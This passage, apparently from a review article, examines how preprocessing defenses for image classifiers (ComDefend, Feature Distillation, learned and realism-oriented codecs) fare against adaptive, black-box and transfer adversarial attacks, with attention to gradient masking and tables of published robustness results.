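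The number of codes an attacker can reach from one starting image matters more. With a budget of 2, each of the 3,072 color values has at most five options, which gives about 2^7,133 possible attacked images. There are enough codes for each image to have its own. With a budget of 8, the number of images rises to about 2^12,557, slightly more than the number of codes, so some images must share a code. This sharing doesn't prevent an attack, because the attacker only needs to find one code that the decoder turns into an image the classifier gets wrong.

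Compression would protect the classifier if it mapped all images within the perturbation budget to the same code, or to codes with harmless differences. Feature Distillation has a rule for when this happens, although its quantization table satisfies the rule only for tiny perturbations. ComDefend has no such rule. It is trained only on clean images, and no term in its loss rewards giving an image and a slightly altered copy the same code. The reconstruction term instead rewards the encoder for preserving differences between images.

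Jia and colleagues answer that the network has learned to withstand strong noise, so a weak perturbation should not affect the code. But the noise is added to the encoder's output, while the perturbation is in its input. The encoder can make the noise harmless by scaling up its outputs, though this also scales up the effect of the perturbation. Suppose it outputs 2 for some bit, and a perturbation would lower this by 3, to −1, and flip the bit. If the encoder multiplies all its outputs by ten, the 2 becomes 20 and is safe from noise, but the same perturbation now lowers it by 30, to −10, and still flips the bit. An attacker also has many ways to produce such a shift, because each bit depends on more than 1,000 color values.

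### Attacking through the rounding step

Every part of ComDefend except the rounding is an ordinary neural network with a usable gradient, so BPDA applies directly. The identity rule suits ComDefend because its output resembles its input. Ding and colleagues measured a structural similarity of 0.93 between clean images and their reconstructions on CIFAR-10, and 0.86 on ImageNet.

A more careful attacker could keep the true gradients of the encoder and decoder and replace only the step between them. The sigmoid's slope at 20 is about two billionths, so an encoder trained to produce large outputs almost eliminates the gradient even before the rounding. Someone who replaced only the rounding might therefore mistake a tiny gradient for a strong defense. Replacing both the sigmoid and the rounding with a single gentler curve, such as σ(z/20), raises the slope at 20 to about 0.01. If the defender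 kept adding noise at test time, the attacker could average gradients over several runs.

Similar defenses had already failed in this way before the ComDefend preprint appeared in November 2018. In April of that year, Athalye and Carlini reduced HGD's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% by running PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, with a budget of 4. HGD's score of 36% against BIM in Jia and colleagues' comparison was therefore not evidence that it could withstand an informed attacker. Athalye and Carlini also used BPDA to reduce Pixel Deflection's accuracy to 0%. That defense replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise, so, like ComDefend, it contains a step with no useful gradient.

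*ME-Net*, a 2019 paper on a different preprocessing defense, concluded that no earlier preprocessing method had been effective against white-box attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defenses, including ME-Net, in whole or in part. They advise attackers to include any preprocessing in the attack if at all possible. ComDefend was not among the thirteen because it appeared at CVPR, and Tramèr and colleagues drew only on papers from the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

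Ding and colleagues published a white-box test of ComDefend, in which they ran PGD with BPDA against the released code on CIFAR-10, using the identity rule and budgets of 2, 4 and 8. ComDefend's accuracy fell significantly even at a budget of 2, where it had kept between 69 and 76% against multi-step attackers who did not know about it. Ding and colleagues were promoting their own defense and had reason to want ComDefend to do badly, but their attack was mild by current standards. The identity rule is the crudest stand-in for the defense's gradient, and the accuracies they highlight come after only 15 steps, whereas Tramèr and colleagues give 1,000 as a typical number. A longer attack, or one that used the encoder's and decoder's own gradients, would probably lower the accuracy further.

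## Independent tests of the two defenses and of later learned codecs

Gradient masking does not protect against an attacker who never uses the defense's gradients. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defenses, including ComDefend and Feature Distillation, against such attackers. Their main attacker can submit images and see the resulting labels, but does not know the classifier's weights or how the defense works.

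### Attacking a copy of the defended classifier

The attacker trains a substitute network on labels from the defended classifier, so the substitute learns to imitate the classifier and the defense together. The attacker then uses the substitute to run a transfer attack.

The attacker asks the defended system to label some share of the classifier's own training images, then trains the substitute on them. Next, the attacker shifts each image in a direction that changes the substitute's score for that image's label, and asks the system to label the shifted copies too. Each round of shifting doubles the training set. The final substitute has only four convolutional layers, while the CIFAR-10 classifier it imitates is a 56-layer ResNet.

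Mahmood and colleagues scored each defense by the accuracy it gained over no defense:

A = D − V

D is robust accuracy with the defense, and V is an undefended classifier's robust accuracy under the same kind of attack. They considered any gain below 25 points marginal, but said they did not aim to show that any defense was broken.

The researchers tested ComDefend with the networks that Jia and colleagues had released. They had to retune Feature Distillation because Liu and colleagues had built it for ImageNet. In a 32×32 image, one 8×8 block covers a sixteenth of the picture, so coarse rounding does more damage than in a large photograph. The researchers tried 100 pairs of quantization steps against FGSM and replaced the original 30 and 20 with 70 and 40. With these steps, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 71%. On Fashion-MNIST, no pair gave both high clean accuracy and high robust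 accuracy.

They also chose the two-pass mode, which has no advantage over one pass if both passes run after the attack.

The table shows results for an untargeted version of BIM with momentum, the attack that did the most damage to the undefended classifiers. Gains are in percentage points.

| Attacker's share of the training data | CIFAR-10, no defense | ComDefend gain | Feature Distillation gain | Fashion-MNIST, no defense | ComDefend gain | Feature Distillation gain |
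|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | +10.9 | −3.6 | 47.5% | +12.3 | −15.0 |
| 25% | 59.7% | +7.8 | −14.6 | 13.5% | +8.9 | −6.6 |
| 50% | 42.6% | −6.7 | −1.0 | 10.7% | +8.0 | −2.0 |
| 75% | 39.2% | −6.3 | +0.7 | 11.4% | +7.6 | −3.9 |
| 100% | 25.9% | +8.4 | +13.8 | 11.1% | +7.4 | −4.3 |

On CIFAR-10, ComDefend's gains and losses nearly cancelled out, averaging about 3 points. On Fashion-MNIST, it helped every time, by 8.84 points on average, but robust accuracy against the best-equipped attacker was only 18.5%. ComDefend reduced clean accuracy by only 4 points on CIFAR-10 and half a point on Fashion-MNIST.

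Feature Distillation's only sizable gain in the table is 13.8 points, on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with all the training data. The gain appeared because the undefended classifier's robust accuracy fell from 43% when the attacker had half the data to 26% when the attacker had all of it. With the defense, robust accuracy was about 40% in both cases. Against PGD, a weaker attack in this test, Feature Distillation gained 19.4 points.

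These gains also seem to leave out the clean accuracy that the defense loses. Under one mild attack, the classifier with Feature Distillation labeled 97% of images correctly, although its clean accuracy was only 71%. This is possible only if the test used mostly images that the defended classifier got right without an attack. If images misclassified without an attack also counted as errors, robust accuracy would be about 28% with Feature Distillation and 24% without it, a gain of about 4 points instead of 13.8.

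Mahmood and colleagues suggest that ComDefend's small gains may have little to do with compression. Earlier work had found that perturbations transfer less well to more complex networks, and ComDefend effectively adds 18 layers to the classifier. They ask whether a deeper classifier alone would help as much, but do not test this.

This attack is also too weak to show how well the defenses would work against a better-informed attacker. Even with all the training data, it left the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 26% accuracy, whereas white-box attacks usually reduce such classifiers to about zero. The paper does not include the perturbation budget for its main attacks, so its accuracy figures are hard to compare with those from other tests.

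### Transfer attacks with a budget of 16

From 2020 on, papers on transfer attacks also used ComDefend and Feature Distillation as test cases. The attackers in these papers compute perturbations on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, without querying the defended system.

In *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020) attacked four classifiers at once with a perturbation budget of 16. Their best attack succeeded on 91.4% of images against Feature Distillation and 90.3% against ComDefend. They do not name the classifier behind the defenses, so it is unclear whether the defenses made any difference.

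*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) does allow that comparison. Wang and He placed both defenses in front of an Inception v3 model trained to resist perturbations transferred from other models, and they also attacked this classifier on its own. The table converts their attack success rates to robust accuracy, again at a budget of 16.

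| Perturbation computed on | Variance tuning | No preprocessing | JPEG | Feature Distillation | ComDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | no | 35.9% | 26.4% | 28.5% | 19.9% |
| Inception v3 | yes | 21.4% | 17.8% | 21.6% | 14.0% |
| Four classifiers | no | 8.7% | 5.8% | 11.2% | 4.9% |
| Four classifiers | yes | 6.4% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 3.8% |

ComDefend lowered the classifier's accuracy in every row. Feature Distillation raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points against perturbations computed on four classifiers, but left it unchanged or lowered it against those computed on another. Some of the losses may come from the compression itself, because these figures also count images that the classifier would have mislabeled after compression even without an attack.

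The attacks' design may explain why compression removed so little. Variance tuning adjusts each step using gradients from 20 randomly altered copies of the image, so the attack depends less on the exact input. All the attacks in the table also compute gradients on resized, padded and rescaled copies. A perturbation that still works after these changes is more likely to survive compression, even though the attacker did not plan for it.

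A better-informed attacker with the same budget could use the same images, and so should do at least as well. But 16 levels is a large budget. By Liu and colleagues' rule, Feature Distillation would need a quantization step above 256 to guarantee removing such a perturbation, far larger than the steps it uses. Zou and colleagues measured a structural similarity of 0.82 between clean images and images from their best attack. Liu and colleagues had reported higher similarity for Feature Distillation's compression, so the attack probably changed the images more than the defense did.

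A defense that fails at a budget of 16 may therefore still offer some protection at 2 or 4. However, Ding and colleagues' ImageNet tests had shown that ComDefend failed almost completely at a budget of 8.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) still includes both defenses in its review of defense methods. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark, includes neither among its five defenses. It does include HGD, the denoiser that Jia and colleagues compared with ComDefend. With perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 and a budget of 16, BIM succeeded against HGD on 6% of images, while the newer attack GRA succeeded on 74%. A defense that withstands older transfer attacks may therefore fail against newer ones.

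### Learned codecs under adaptive attack

ComDefend is a learned codec, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct images. Räber and colleagues tested whether newer codecs, designed for ordinary image compression, protect ImageNet classifiers better, but they did not test ComDefend or Feature Distillation.

They were particularly interested in realism, which they distinguish from distortion. Distortion is the average difference between a reconstructed image and its original. Realism is how closely reconstructed images as a group resemble natural ones, whether or not each matches its own original. If a codec discards the exact texture of a tree's leaves, it can keep distortion low by filling the area with a blur, or it can look more realistic by inventing plausible leaves. Codecs that aim for both use a training loss of the form

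L = rate + λD − βR

where the rate is the number of bits needed to store the image, D is distortion and R is realism. A larger β puts more weight on realism.

Hyperprior and ELIC are codecs trained for low distortion. HiFiC adds training for realism to a Hyperprior-style codec, and CRDR has an adjustable β, so the same codec can run at low or high realism. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 when images pass through each codec first, under attacks with a budget of 4.

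| Codec | Clean | Defense-unaware PGD | White-box PGD | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 0.98% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

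The last column's stand-in is a network trained to imitate the codec. The attack using it ran for 100 steps, while the others ran for 10, so comparing the last two columns does not isolate the effect of a better stand-in.

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. White-box PGD did not lower accuracy, while an attack that ignored the codec cut it to 49%. Knowing the codec should not make an attack weaker, so the codec's gradients must have been misleading or useless. Räber and colleagues confirmed this by replacing those gradients with random numbers and running PGD for 400 steps. Accuracy was 79%, the same as with the codec's own gradients. With gradients from the trained stand-in, it fell to 0.98%.

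Against CRDR, an attack using the codec's own gradients was much stronger than one using the identity rule, which left the high-realism version at 56%. Identity BPDA, the version that needs the least compute, works well against JPEG and Hyperprior, but a codec that redraws fine detail is harder to approximate with the identity. An evaluation using only identity BPDA would have greatly overestimated CRDR's robustness.

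### Whether realism makes the difference

Räber and colleagues argue that realism makes a codec harder to attack. A realistic codec avoids the blurs and artifacts that can confuse a classifier trained on natural photographs, and the details it invents may hide what is left of the perturbation. Their best evidence comes from CRDR, a single codec whose realism they could adjust. In their tests, robust accuracy rose steadily as realism increased. Distortion helped only up to a point, because too little left the perturbation in place and too much destroyed the content of the image.

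High-realism CRDR had 34.5% robust accuracy under the strongest adaptive attack with 10 steps and a budget of 4. This attack took its gradients from CRDR at a different realism setting. Longer attacks lowered the accuracy considerably. The next table shows results for white-box PGD with the same budget on 5,000 images.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
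| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

The advantage of high realism shrinks from 20 points to about 12. Part of it comes from higher clean accuracy, which is 62% at high realism and 46% at low, but the high-realism version also keeps more of its correct answers after 400 steps, 31% compared with 17%. With a budget of 8, the high-realism version falls to 6.5% and the low-realism version to 1.5%.

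To check whether realism merely hides the gradient, Räber and colleagues measured how rough the loss is around attacked images, since a rough loss gives an attacker misleading directions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.05 for the bare classifier, 0.33 for low-realism CRDR and 0.32 for high-realism CRDR. The codec makes the loss much rougher, but adding realism does not make it rougher. They also point out that high-realism CRDR nearly always fails as a defense at large attack budgets, which would be unlikely if its gradients were useless.

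Neither check rules out partial gradient masking. At a budget of 8, PGD left high-realism CRDR with 24.3% accuracy when it used the codec's own gradients and 21.2% when it used gradients from a less realistic setting. Against low-realism CRDR, its own gradients worked best. This suggests that realism makes the gradients somewhat less useful for attacks, by about 3 points in this test. At a budget of 16, the trained stand-in was also more effective than the codec's own gradients, leaving 8% accuracy rather than 14%. Räber and colleagues acknowledge that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent. They did not run these stronger variants for 400 steps, so the true robust accuracy at a budget of 4 may be below 19%.

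Comparisons between different codecs give weaker support to the hypothesis that realism improves robustness. Under the most effective attack on each codec, classifier accuracy is 11.8% with HiFiC and 0.98% with Hyperprior, but it is 16.4% with ELIC, which isn't trained for realism. ELIC is also more robust than HiFiC when the classifier is a vision transformer instead of a ResNet. Realism may help within one codec design, but other differences between designs can matter more.

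The most realistic codecs use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Räber and colleagues left these codecs out because attacking them takes too much computing power, but they attacked a related defense that uses a diffusion model to clean up images without compressing them. After about 100 attack steps with a budget of 8, accuracy was roughly 20%, compared with 9% for high-realism CRDR. This fits the realism hypothesis, but the test covered only 64 images and took two high-end GPUs two days. They also did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds, so the random variation in the codec results is unknown.

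### Repeated compression

Räber and colleagues found that gradient masking accounted for most of the apparent benefit of compressing an image many times, a defense that had looked promising in an earlier paper by the same group. With 50 rounds of JPEG and an attack budget of 8, a ResNet-50 kept 68% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7% when the attacker computed them through just one. A classifier protected by a single round had 5.5% accuracy.

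They also computed perturbations through 25 rounds of compression and tested them on the classifier without compression. Accuracy was 79%, compared with 81% on clean images, so the long chain of gradients had produced perturbations that hardly worked even without the defense.

Shin and Song's smooth rounding function, which this attack used for JPEG, is a likely explanation. The slope of round(x) + (x − round(x))³ is 3(x − round(x))², which is zero when x is a whole number. After one JPEG pass, most coefficients are close to multiples of their quantization steps, so each further pass multiplies the gradient by nearly zero. Anyone who computed gradients through both passes of Feature Distillation's two-pass mode would have the same problem.

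### Adding a codec to an adversarially trained classifier

Preprocessing defenses are attractive partly because they can, in principle, be added to any classifier, including one that already resists attacks. Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of 11 of the best ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. All 11 became less accurate on clean images and at every attack budget they tried. They lost 1 to 3 points on clean images and 4 to 6 under PGD with a budget of 4.

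These classifiers were also much more robust without the codec. At a budget of 4, they kept between 58% and 71% accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 with CRDR kept 36% after 10 steps of PGD and 19% after 400. Räber and colleagues suggest that CRDR may discard features that robust models rely on, or that adversarial training may have fitted these models too closely to clean ImageNet images and the noise PGD produces, so that compressed images differ too much from what they were trained on. They did not test either explanation.
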